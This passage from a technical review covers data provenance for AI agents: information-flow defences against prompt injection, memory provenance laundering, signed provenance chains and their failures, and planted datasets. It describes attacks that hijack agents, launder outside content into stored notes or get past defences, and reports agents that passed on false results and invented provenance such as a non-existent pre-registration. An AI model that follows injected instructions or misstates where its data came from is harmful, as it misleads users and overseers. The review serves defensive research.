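A flag is a better reason to check a record than to discard it. The company could look up the payments behind the 5,900 flagged records, which is far less work than checking all 100,000. It could also use the source and load-date columns to judge records in batches. For a job that loaded 1,000 rows, the detector in the example would flag about 50 if all the rows were real and about 950 if all were synthetic.

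The batch calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. A detector that has learned to recognise particular tables might flag most of a genuine batch because the format is unfamiliar. Testing in batches also doesn't help to find a single test row that a script has written among thousands of real balances.

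## Systems that carry provenance through an agent's run

A provenance mark on a row helps an agent only while it stays attached to the data. Once the agent copies the row into a prompt and the model writes a sentence, a payment order or a note, software has to work out which marks the new text should carry. Databases can do this exactly for many queries, but any part of a language model's prompt may influence any word of its output. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls tracking individual values through a model an open problem.

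### The cautious rule

One safe solution is to assume that everything the model read influenced what it wrote. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. Each piece of data has a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and a model's output gets the least trusted label among its inputs. Labels can also be sets of people. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four may have influenced a summary of both. The rule needs only an ordering of labels and a way to combine them, so a company could also use labels such as "ledger" and "test".

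The drawback of the cautious rule is that one synthetic document makes everything the agent writes afterwards count as synthetic. Suppose the refund agent reads 49 genuine documents and one synthetic one, then writes a report with one sentence drawn from each. All 50 sentences get the label "synthetic", although 49 come from genuine documents. If the company forbids the agent to act on synthetic data, the whole report is unusable. Anything the agent writes later is unusable too, because the synthetic document is still in the conversation.

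This would happen often. If 1% of a company's records are synthetic and an agent reads 50 records at random, the chance that it reads at least one synthetic record is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If it reads 200, the chance is about 87%.

Labels also spread through decisions. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes its plan before it reads any data. If a step in the plan runs only because of something in an untrusted email, the result of that step is untrusted too. For example, the agent might plan to refund the ledger balance if an email says the account is closed. The refund is then untrusted because it depends on the email, even though the balance comes from the ledger.

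A less strict approach, which Costa and colleagues describe but do not use, finds which inputs influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. If a summary of C-17's account does not depend on the synthetic document, the model can write it again from the other 49. The new summary can carry a clean label because the synthetic document was not in the model's input. This takes an extra analysis and a second generation for every answer.

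### Recording the run and matching text afterwards

Some systems record what the agent does, without restricting it, so that people can trace errors later. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV model to cover agents. Its software logs each prompt, the model and its settings, the response and every tool call, and links them to the rest of the workflow in one graph. A developer only has to add a one-line marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model.

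Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings, and an agent chooses the settings for the next layer. Each choice affects the next, so an early error can spread through the whole print. If an engineer finds a bad choice, they can use the graph to trace it back to the sensor data and forward to every later choice that depended on it. Souza and colleagues demonstrate five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but they did not measure how accurate the answers were or how much the logging slowed the agent.

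The graph treats each call to a model as a single step, so if a prompt contained 50 documents, the response has 50 possible sources. If one of them turns out to be synthetic, the graph can show which outputs might need correcting, but not which ones were based on it.

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) estimates where each sentence an agent writes came from by comparing it with the input documents. The software finds the passage in each document that is closest in meaning to the sentence, then gives the sentence the source labels of the document with the best match. The less similar the sentence and the matched passage are, the more of the sentence the software attributes to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

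The team tested the method on ten Chinese questions, each with web pages for the model to read. The method classified each sentence of the answer as coming mainly from the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. It was right for 79%, 72% and 66% of sentences in answers from three different models. In longer sessions made by joining these questions together, accuracy was between 55% and 63%. The reference labels covered only 71 sentences, and people produced them with a model's help.

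Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence was right only 41% to 57% of the time. A web page may have thousands of sentences and a user's prompt only two or three, so the page is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Taking only the best passage from each document removes most of the longer document's advantage. It also takes about 12 seconds per question on one graphics processor instead of more than 200, and the agent does not have to wait for the result.

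These results are not good enough for the refund agent. The ledger row and the test row both come from tools, so knowing the type of source would not separate them. Text matching can't distinguish the ledger row from its warehouse copy, since the two are identical. The software's confidence is also little help, as Hou and colleagues found it was a poor indicator of which type of source was right.

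In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) instead ask the agent to report where it got each value it passes to a tool, and whether it copied, derived or generated that value. They don't fully trust these reports, with good reason, since models often cite passages they did not use. Their system combines the reports with a classifier trained on earlier runs, a list of permitted values and a second model that judges doubtful cases. On two standard tests, it blocked 94.3% of the hostile actions that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

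### Enforcing labels outside the model

Other systems use labels to decide what the agent may do. Most defend against instructions that an outsider hides in an email or web page to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The common benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel and office software, and 629 cases in which the agent also comes across hidden instructions.

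Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, avoids much of the over-labelling by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work, so that model's conversation stays trusted. When a tool returns an untrusted value, Fides stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text behind it. If a task requires reading the text, for example to summarise it, Fides gives it to a second model that has no tools.

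Each argument of a tool call also has its own label. A company can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body. The refund company could require a ledger label on both the customer number and the amount. Labels can also apply to single fields in a tool's result. If a search returns 49 ledger rows and one test row, each with its own label, Fides hides only the test row.

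With suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When both agents ran under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Without enforcement, its extra machinery reduced task success by 6.3% compared with the simple agent.

CaMeL, a related system by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further and turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any data. Untrusted data can then fill in values but cannot change which steps run. To measure the drawbacks of this approach, Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, with nobody available to approve actions that a defence had blocked.

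| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. According to its developers' figures, it also needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as a plain agent. CaMeL writes its program in advance, which does not suit open-ended work, where the agent learns what to do next from what it reads. Sequeira and colleagues cite a result of 0% for CaMeL on a benchmark of such tasks.

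Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' own system, needs no changes to the agent. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and Kairos checks every file operation and network request that crosses the machine's boundary. It has no access to the model's internals, so it works out labels again at the boundary. It keeps a list of all values the agent has received from trusted sources. If a value that steers an action, such as a recipient or a command, matches one on the list, Kairos treats it as trusted. The match must be exact, apart from capitalization and spacing.

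If there is no match, Kairos postpones the decision, in many cases holding the action back while the agent continues working on a temporary copy of its files. A second model then looks at the user's request and at what has happened since, and decides whether to release the action. When the team switched off this review and refused every unmatched action, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. The second model increased token use by about 18% in ordinary runs and 34% under attack.

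Kairos reduced task completion more on open-ended tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos and 55.5% without it, partly because later steps often needed an action that Kairos was still holding back. When another model rewrote the attacks to get past the defence, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

Matching by value works better for email addresses than for amounts of money. If the refund agent has read the ledger row of another customer whose balance really is 900, then 900 is on the trusted list and a payment of 900 to C-17 would pass. If the agent correctly adds two ledger balances of 120 and 30, the total of 150 matches nothing on the list, and Kairos has to call the second model. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. A company would also have to set Kairos to check the amount, since the system allows untrusted values in parts of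 an action that do not steer it.

### Origin labels inside the model

Unlike the systems described so far, *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) changes the model itself so that it treats text differently according to its source. The application gives every token one of four labels: system instructions, the model's own earlier output, input from the user or another trusted source, and untrusted content. The model receives each label with its token.

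The label has its main effect in the attention step, in which the model decides how much each token should draw on each earlier one. The model computes a score for every such pair, and Zhang, Huang and Gu add a learned number that depends only on the two labels:

score = (usual score) + B(label of the reading token, label of the token being read)

B starts at zero for most pairs of labels, but at a large negative value when tokens in the model's own output or the user's text attend to untrusted content. The next step raises e to the power of each score, so a B of −10, for example, would divide an untrusted token's relative weight by about 22,000. The model can then barely use that token, whatever it contains.

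The researchers retrained four small models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of attacks unlike those in the training data, the success rate was 0.05% or less, compared with 3% to 84% for the original models. When the researchers set B to zero in the retrained models, attacks succeeded in 12% to 98% of cases, so the protection came mainly from B. Attacks optimised with full access to one model's internal values succeeded in less than 2% of cases.

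On general questions, a judge preferred the retrained model's answer to the original's between 43% and 61% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% means equal quality. But this test covers general instruction-following and doesn't measure the method's main drawback, which arises when the model needs information from untrusted documents. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the method suppresses legitimate untrusted content just as strongly as an attack. In their training examples, only the hostile sentence was labelled untrusted, and the harmless text around it counted as trusted. Developers of a real application usually know only that a whole web page came from outside. If they label the whole page untrusted, the model can barely use any of it.

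For known test data, that is the right result, because the refund agent has no reason to read the 900. But leaving the row out of the prompt would achieve the same thing without retraining. The retraining took eight data-centre processors, and customers who use a model through a company's online service cannot do it.

### Provenance laundering in stored notes

Tracking provenance is harder for all of these systems when an agent saves notes for later sessions. Many agents store only a model's short rewrite of the original text, which often no longer shows where the information came from. This is the provenance laundering described in Section 1. In a later session, an instruction from a stranger's web page can look like one of the user's own habits.

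In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that 96% to 100% of the notes from tasks derived from AgentDojo presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. The notes did not always cause immediate harm. When one small model wrote them, 99% lost the true origin of their content, but only 8% of cases led to an unauthorised action. Counting only successful attacks would therefore miss most of the damage to the records.

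Their defence keeps the origin in separate fields that the platform fills in and the model cannot change. There are six levels of authority, from "unknown" and "external" up to "confirmed by the user" and "system". A claim in a note gets no more authority than the weakest source that supports it:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its supporting sources

The cautious rule applies here too, but to each claim separately rather than to everything the model read. If a note combines 49 genuine documents and a synthetic one, a balance in it that rests only on the ledger keeps the ledger's level. The software finds a claim's sources through stored references or, failing that, by matching details such as account numbers and file names. If several sources match, it uses the weakest. The agent may read and recall external information, but it can make a payment only with support that the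 user has confirmed.

In the main tests, the defence blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed every confirmed legitimate one. Without it, and with notes written by a 14-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded in 49% of the AgentDojo cases and 93% of the synthetic ones. The defence's result follows almost directly from its rule, because each legitimate case came with a record of the user's confirmation and the attacks had none. Performance fell when records were missing or forged. With 20% of the origin data missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate actions. With 10% of confirmations forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

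Putting the origin into the text of the note did not help by itself. In two tests with synthetic cases, attacks succeeded 97% and 100% of the time when the model included readable source information in its notes but no software enforced it. The check is a fixed rule that calls no model, so its main drawback is likely to be the confirmations users must give. Xu, Xiao and colleagues did not study how people respond to frequent confirmation requests.

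*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that fixes a note's authority when the agent saves it, based on the channel the information came through. Information from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can inform one, and untrusted content cannot justify one. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, including the agent's summary of it and the output of a trusted tool that merely repeats it. An action based on such content needs support from at least two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

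Louck tested five approaches with eight models. "Laundered" in the table means the content had lost its origin through a summary, a trusted tool or several untrusted items that agreed with each other.

| How the system decides whether a note can justify an action | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 84% | 68% |
| Score for how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
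| Stored links to earlier records | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that cover only one session, as in CaMeL and Fides | 84% | 68% |
| Authority fixed when the agent saves the note | 0% | 0% |

All five approaches allowed every legitimate action that had proper support. The stored links failed because summarizing can break them, and because a trusted tool that repeats untrusted content creates a genuine link to a trusted source. The figures for the rival approaches come from Louck's versions of them, not the original systems.

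In a separate test across different kinds of attack, task success with Louck's method was 95.9%, the same as with no defence. Without the rule that lets two trusted sources support an action, success fell to 77%. Each decision takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a model that inspects the text. Louck also used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a simplified version of the system, with three notes and up to two sessions, and found no way for untrusted content to cause an action without proper support.

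The proof assumes that the software labels each channel correctly and that the two supporting sources are independent. The refund company could easily violate the second assumption by counting the ledger and its warehouse copy as two sources.

### False data without hidden instructions

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, explains that a complete record of a run is not enough because what influenced an action may not support it. A false note can cause a payment without being evidence that the payment is due. PROV-AGENT's graph records influence, so it can show that the agent read the test row before paying, but not whether the row was a good reason to pay.

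Wang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their survey's catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance. In the refund company, such a test might involve adding a test row, letting the nightly job copy it and letting the agent save a note about it. In a later session, the tester would check whether the payment system still had a record of where the 900 came from. Each study in this section tests only part of that chain. The survey also found that few works report records that would reveal later tampering. Louck's system keeps such a log for auditors, so removing it changed neither the number of successful attacks nor the number of completed tasks. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed their citations, so it may have missed relevant benchmarks and systems.

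Most of the protection figures above concern hostile instructions and do not apply directly to false data. As *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) points out, text given to a language model can act as both data and instructions, so its integrity must also include correctness. Most of these defences, however, deal only with instructions.

In Fides, for example, the second model can read an untrusted document and return only "yes" or "no", and a company may decide to accept that answer for important actions. Such a short answer leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but if the question is whether C-17 has closed the account, a false "yes" is enough to trigger a wrong refund. Similarly, passing a hidden value to a tool by name keeps the planning model from obeying the text, but any false figure in it still reaches the message or report.

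Defences that control an agent's actions also do little to protect its answers. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that comes only from the agent's reply, and Sequeira and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent merely summarises an email incorrectly. Louck reports that untrusted notes continued to bias answers under every defence, including Louck's own, which by design blocks only actions. An agent like OpenAI's data agent could therefore still report a false figure to a manager who then acts on it.

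Kairos assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise where a value came from. A hostile or manipulated agent might do so, but an agent that has picked up a test row by accident has no reason to, which can make false data easier to handle in this respect.

These systems can help with false data when a false value would determine an action and its label shows where it came from. The usual labels are too coarse for this. Costa and colleagues give a search of a company's own database as an example of a trusted source, but that is where the refund agent found the 900. To keep the test row from determining a payment, the company would have to label individual rows and require a ledger label for the amount. Fides could then block the payment, unless the developer's script had labeled the row "ledger".

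## How provenance metadata fails under attack

An attacker who wanted the refund agent to pay out 900 could falsely label the developer's test row "ledger", or delete any part of the row's history that indicated it was a test. Cryptographic signatures can expose some of this tampering, depending on what they cover and who holds the keys.

### A signed chain of entries

In *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (2009), Hasan, Sion and Winslett designed a tamper-evident history for any data item, such as a file or a database row. It relies on two standard tools, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

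The software builds the history one entry at a time:

1. When someone changes the item, the software writes an entry with that person's identity, a description of the change and a hash of the item's new contents.
2. It calculates a hash of the entry.
3. It joins this hash to the previous entry's checksum and signs the result with the person's private key. The signature becomes the new entry's checksum.

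In simplified form, the checksum of entry *i* is

Cᵢ = Signᵢ(hash(entry *i*) | Cᵢ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "joined to". Each checksum therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose the ledger program enters C-17's balance as 200, an accountant corrects it to 120, and the nightly job copies the row. The copy's history has three entries. If somebody changes the accountant's entry to 900, the accountant's signature no longer matches. If they delete that entry, the job's checksum fails, because the job calculated it from the accountant's checksum and the entry before it is now the ledger program's. Swapping two entries or inserting a new one is detectable for the same reason. Even the accountant can't rewrite the correction later without detection, because a new signature would change the accountant's checksum and the job's checksum would fail.

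An auditor who can read the full description of each change can also undo the changes one by one and compare the hash at every step, which exposes a change that has no entry. The scheme also handles copies, since copying an item copies its history and adds an entry for the copy. Hasan and colleagues measured a 1% to 13% increase in running time for typical workloads.

The end of the chain is less secure. If D, E and F wrote the last three entries, in that order, F can remove E's entry with D's cooperation, and Hasan and colleagues write that technical means alone cannot prevent this. The beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so whoever holds the item can drop the newest entries and restore the matching old contents. For example, after the company has refunded C-17, the ledger balance is 0. If someone restores the row and its history to the day before the refund, the agent finds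 a correctly signed balance of 120 and may pay again. The company could prevent this by regularly giving the newest checksum to an outside party, because a shortened chain would not match it.

An outside copy of the checksum doesn't help if the first entry is false, because a script that writes 900 and signs its own entry starts a valid chain. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes the same limit for photo and video software, which can attest that it received certain pixels but not that they came from the camera's sensor. A stolen key is no easier to detect, because the thief's entries look the same as the owner's.

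The chain can also omit an input. Hasan and colleagues chose not to record who reads an item, because a person can always read it through an unmonitored channel and retype it elsewhere. This gap is serious for agents because their work is largely reading. If the refund agent reads the test row and then writes a note, the note's chain starts at the writing and leaves out the test row. The systems in the previous section can log what an agent reads, but only when it reads through a tool they control.

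### Metadata lost in transit

Hasan and colleagues also left out the complete removal of a history. They argued that this is often a minor threat, because a buyer who expects a record will be highly suspicious of a cow without one. That argument holds only if nearly every genuine item has a record.

The best-known provenance scheme for photos and videos comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its content credentials are signed statements, attached to a file, about who or what created it and how it was edited. A hash of the file's bytes ties the statements to the file. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that recompressing an image or converting it to another format breaks this tie, even if the picture looks the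 same and no attacker is involved. C2PA also permits looser ties, based on the image's appearance or a watermark, but an attacker can craft different content that matches them.

A missing label is weak evidence of where an image came from. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators supported C2PA-style labels and 38% had adequate watermarking.

A rule that rejects unlabelled rows is practical only once almost all real rows are labelled. Suppose a company's table has 990 real rows and 10 test rows, and an attacker has stripped the labels from all the test rows. If 30% of the real rows have a signed origin label, 703 rows are unlabelled and only 1.4% of those are test rows. If all but one of the real rows have a label, 11 rows are unlabelled and 10 of them are test rows.

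Credentials can also become useless without any change to the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State. Its credentials passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was the same. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

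### Valid credentials on false content

In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photos with C2PA credentials. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would also sign a picture taken by a camera without credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera accepted image data that its sensor had not captured and signed it correctly, so the first entry in the provenance record was false even though the cryptography was unbroken. Nikon suspended its C2PA service in September.

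A credential can also mislead by what it omits. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an AI model and added an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-made. They then signed each image with a credential that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that an AI system made an image, so the credential was valid. The credential therefore suggested ordinary human editing, even though the watermark identified the image as AI-made.

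A program that runs both checks can easily find the contradiction. The researchers' program correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including some they had compressed, cropped or degraded before signing. It would find no contradiction if the generator hadn't added a watermark or if someone had removed it. The researchers signed the images with certificates they had made themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an issuer on a validator's trusted list would have certified them.

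A signature may not cover all the information displayed with a credential. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's location in a part of the file that C2PA lets the signer leave unsigned, so that people can remove the location for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one such photo, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that someone could replace the trusted timestamp, which states when the camera or software signed the file, without detection. The company would have the same problem if its signature covered C-17's customer number and balance but not the column that marks test rows. Anyone with write access could then clear the mark without invalidating the signature.

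### Malicious software with valid attestations

Software packages provide the clearest public cases of attackers getting a trusted issuer to vouch for bad content. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, a build service can publish an attestation with each package. The attestation names the source repository and the automated process that built the package.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of widely used programming tools. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). All the versions had valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project behind a leading standard for build attestations, explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's release process and used that process's identity to publish. The attestations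 correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a user who checked for exactly those names would have accepted the packages.

SLSA blames the build platform for the attack, not its own standard. Level 3 of the standard requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key. npm's built-in attestations meet only Level 2, which does not require this isolation. SLSA says a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it concedes that even a Level 3 attestation shows only that the platform faithfully turned source code into a package, not that the source code was harmless. It also concedes that reaching Level 3 on GitHub means trusting whoever controls a shared build procedure.

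The attack left evidence outside the attestations. Both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and a failed run should not publish anything. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying attestations do not check a run's outcome.

Later cases showed that the weakness was not limited to TanStack. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reported that attackers hijacked a build process in June and compromised 32 Red Hat packages with valid attestations. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) described ten malicious versions of another tool, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported one more such package in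 September. These cases don't establish what share of packages with attestations is malicious.

A company that has its nightly job sign every row it writes faces the same risk. An attacker who gets code into that job can write a balance of 900 for C-17 to the warehouse, with a valid signature that names the right job and gives the ledger as the source. For software, SLSA describes a remedy in which independent parties rebuild a package from the same source on their own machines and compare the results. The company could likewise have a separate system recalculate the warehouse table from the ledger. Any difference would expose tampering in the nightly job, but the check would not catch a false entry in the ledger itself.

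### Genuine records made to look synthetic

Attackers can also use provenance marks to discredit a true record. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes attacks that make authentic content appear synthetic, and vice versa. In one of its scenarios, recounted by The Decoder, an attacker makes a tiny AI edit to a real photo, and verification tools then label the photo "AI-generated". The label is accurate about the edit, but viewers will probably take it to mean that the event never happened. Nemecek and colleagues also cite attacks that transplant a watermark from one image to another, which could put an AI generator's mark on a real photo.

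Suppose the refund company's ledger has a row showing that C-17's bank has already taken back the 120. If someone labels that row as a test, an agent that ignores test data will pay C-17 a second time. Anyone who can add the label can hide any row from such an agent. If an agent discards unlabelled rows, stripping a row's label also hides it. The company therefore needs to control who can label ledger rows as tests as strictly as it controls who can create rows.

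The Decoder reports that 40 of the signal combinations in the study gave only lower-confidence results or no reliable conclusion, and that Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results. An agent could treat a weak or contradictory label, like a detector's flag, as a reason to check a row.

### Rankings that assume honest labels

Some search systems for language models use source labels to decide which documents the model sees. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version. Their system measures how closely a document matches the question and multiplies the result by a weight for the type of source:

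score = similarity × weight of the source type

The researchers themselves set the weight at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested the system with ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained false medical claims written to match the questions closely.

The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of false documents changed much less, falling from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 results to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. With only ten questions, a difference of two results could easily be due to chance.

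Both results also depend on accurate labels. Every false document was correctly labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so the system could identify weak sources from their metadata. The invented example below uses the paper's weights to show what a false label would do.

| Document | Similarity | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate blog post | 0.90 | Blog | 0.45 |
| Accurate study | 0.75 | Peer-reviewed | 0.71 |
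| False article with an honest label | 0.80 | AI-generated | 0.24 |
| False article with a false label | 0.80 | Peer-reviewed | 0.76 |

Falsifying its label moves the false article from last place to first, ahead of a blog post that would have outranked it in a search that ignored labels. The ranking therefore gives attackers a new reason to falsify labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the weights could bypass the penalty, and they found that false documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress.

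### Planted datasets

The most direct evidence on planted data comes from *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), which tested whether an outsider could change research agents' conclusions just by publishing a manipulated dataset. The outsider had no access to the agents and hid no instructions in the data.

The experiment covered five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic, one of the researchers made two manipulated versions of public data. One contradicted the original finding, and the other exaggerated it or its effect. The Philadelphia data, for example, ended in mid-2018, so the researcher added invented stops up to the end of 2024. Each manipulated dataset came with a misleading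 description that argued for the false conclusion.

The team placed one version at a time on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle or the Open Science Framework. To avoid misleading the public, they kept the datasets private and gave the agents a search tool that made them look public. A different researcher wrote the agents' instructions, none of which mentioned a dataset. Some were a single neutral sentence, some gave more detail, and some asked for a critical analysis. Three agents each worked on every combination of topic, version and instruction five times, for 450 runs in total. An AI judge scored the results, and its scores agreed well with a human's on a sample of 45 runs (Cohen's kappa of 0.80).

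The agents downloaded the manipulated dataset in 84% of runs. In 50%, the final report included its false results with no caveat about the data and no sign of suspicion. In another 10%, it included them but added a caveat or noted a problem. The agents flagged the manipulation in 27 runs, or 6%, and in 23 of those they attributed the problem to an error in the data or method, not to malice.

| Agent | False results reported without a caveat | Manipulation flagged |
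|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The direction of the manipulation made no measurable difference. False results appeared, with or without a caveat, in 58% of runs with datasets that exaggerated a finding and 60% of runs with datasets that contradicted one. The topic mattered more, with false results appearing without a caveat in 36% of runs on self-driving cars and 69% of runs on AI and motivation, a newer question on which the agents may have had weaker expectations.

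Asking for a critical analysis reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%, but it did not make the agents reliably better at noticing manipulation. They downloaded the manipulated dataset less often, and when they did, they more often dropped it as unsuitable for the analysis. An attacker could respond by making the dataset easier to find and better suited to common methods.

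Some agents also added false provenance. One wrote that the manipulated dataset was pre-registered, meaning its creators had published their research plan in advance. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper about the original dataset also cited the manipulated one. In some runs, the agent found both datasets but still accepted the manipulated data and questioned the methods behind the original, in line with criticisms in the misleading description.

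### The checks that helped

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences in another 450 runs, all with the short, neutral instructions. One told the agent to act as a rigorous and critical scientist. The other added a provenance audit, in which the agent had to do the following for each dataset:

- look for credible publications that use it
- look at signs of popularity, such as downloads and stars
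- check for odd statistics, such as impossible values
- compare it with other datasets on the same topic
- consider whether someone had manipulated it deliberately

| Condition | Agent used the manipulated data | False results reported, with or without a caveat | Manipulation flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Critical scientist | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Critical scientist with audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

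False results appeared without any caveat in 16.7% of runs with the critical scientist and in none with the audit. Using three agents also helped, because they often missed the manipulation in different runs. With the audit, at least one of them flagged it in 96% of cases.

Inconsistency with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high overall risk rating, followed by odd statistics. Publications and popularity were weaker predictors, and the general question about manipulation was not among the strongest. However, this analysis compares the agent's score on each check with the overall rating the same agent gave afterwards, so it shows only which checks the agents relied on. The team did not test the checks separately, so the results don't show which ones would have caught the manipulation alone.

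The two checks that counted most examine the data's contents more than its origin. They can detect forged data that contains impossible values or contradicts every other source. None of the manipulated datasets was designed to pass the audit, so its perfect result against unqualified false reports may not hold once attackers know what it checks. An attacker could publish several datasets that agree with each other, which would look like independent support unless the agent discovered their common source. Popularity is even easier to fake, because every platform in the study except GitHub counts an owner's own downloads.

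The audit raised few false alarms. It advised against using an original dataset in three cases (2%), and each of those datasets did contain statistical oddities. But every run included a manipulated dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent with this audit would behave in ordinary research, where most searches may find none. All five topics also concern social or technical controversies, and the results may differ in fields where agents have firmer knowledge to check the data against.

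### Narrowing, attribution and recall

Defenders of signed provenance can accept all these cases and still argue that signatures are worth having. They reduce the number of parties who can lie, make a lie traceable to somebody, and let a company withdraw a bad source and everything derived from it.

The refund company could give the ledger program a private key that no other program can use, so that fewer programs could pass off false records as the ledger's. The developer's script might still write "ledger" in the origin column, but it could not produce the ledger's signature, so an agent or payment system that required the signature would reject the 900. This would prevent accidental mislabelling and most deliberate forgery. It would fail if the developer ran the test through the ledger program itself, which would sign the test entry like any other.

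The software cases support the claim in part. According to SLSA, even Level 2 attestations stop outsiders from passing off a package as the product of a repository they do not control. The personal blog AutoDoc Security Notes gives an example in *Last week I told you to check provenance*. Attackers used a stolen credential to publish malicious versions of Axios, another npm package, by hand. The genuine versions had provenance and the malicious ones did not, so a user who required provenance would have rejected the malicious Axios versions but accepted the malicious TanStack packages, which had it.

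The reduction also depends on whose signatures the reader accepts and on how the registry decides who may publish under a name. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that a naming flaw in npm's publishing system exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads.

Attribution works best among people who know each other and have something to lose. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who misreads a patient's test results and later alters the diagnosis. A signed chain would let an auditor show what the doctor originally wrote, and it would prevent two colleagues from shifting the blame onto an innocent doctor. But a signature identifies a key rather than the person using it. The attestations on the malicious TanStack packages named the victim, though they still helped investigators by pointing to the release process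 the attackers had used. The planted datasets came from pseudonymous accounts, so signatures would have led back only to the pseudonyms.

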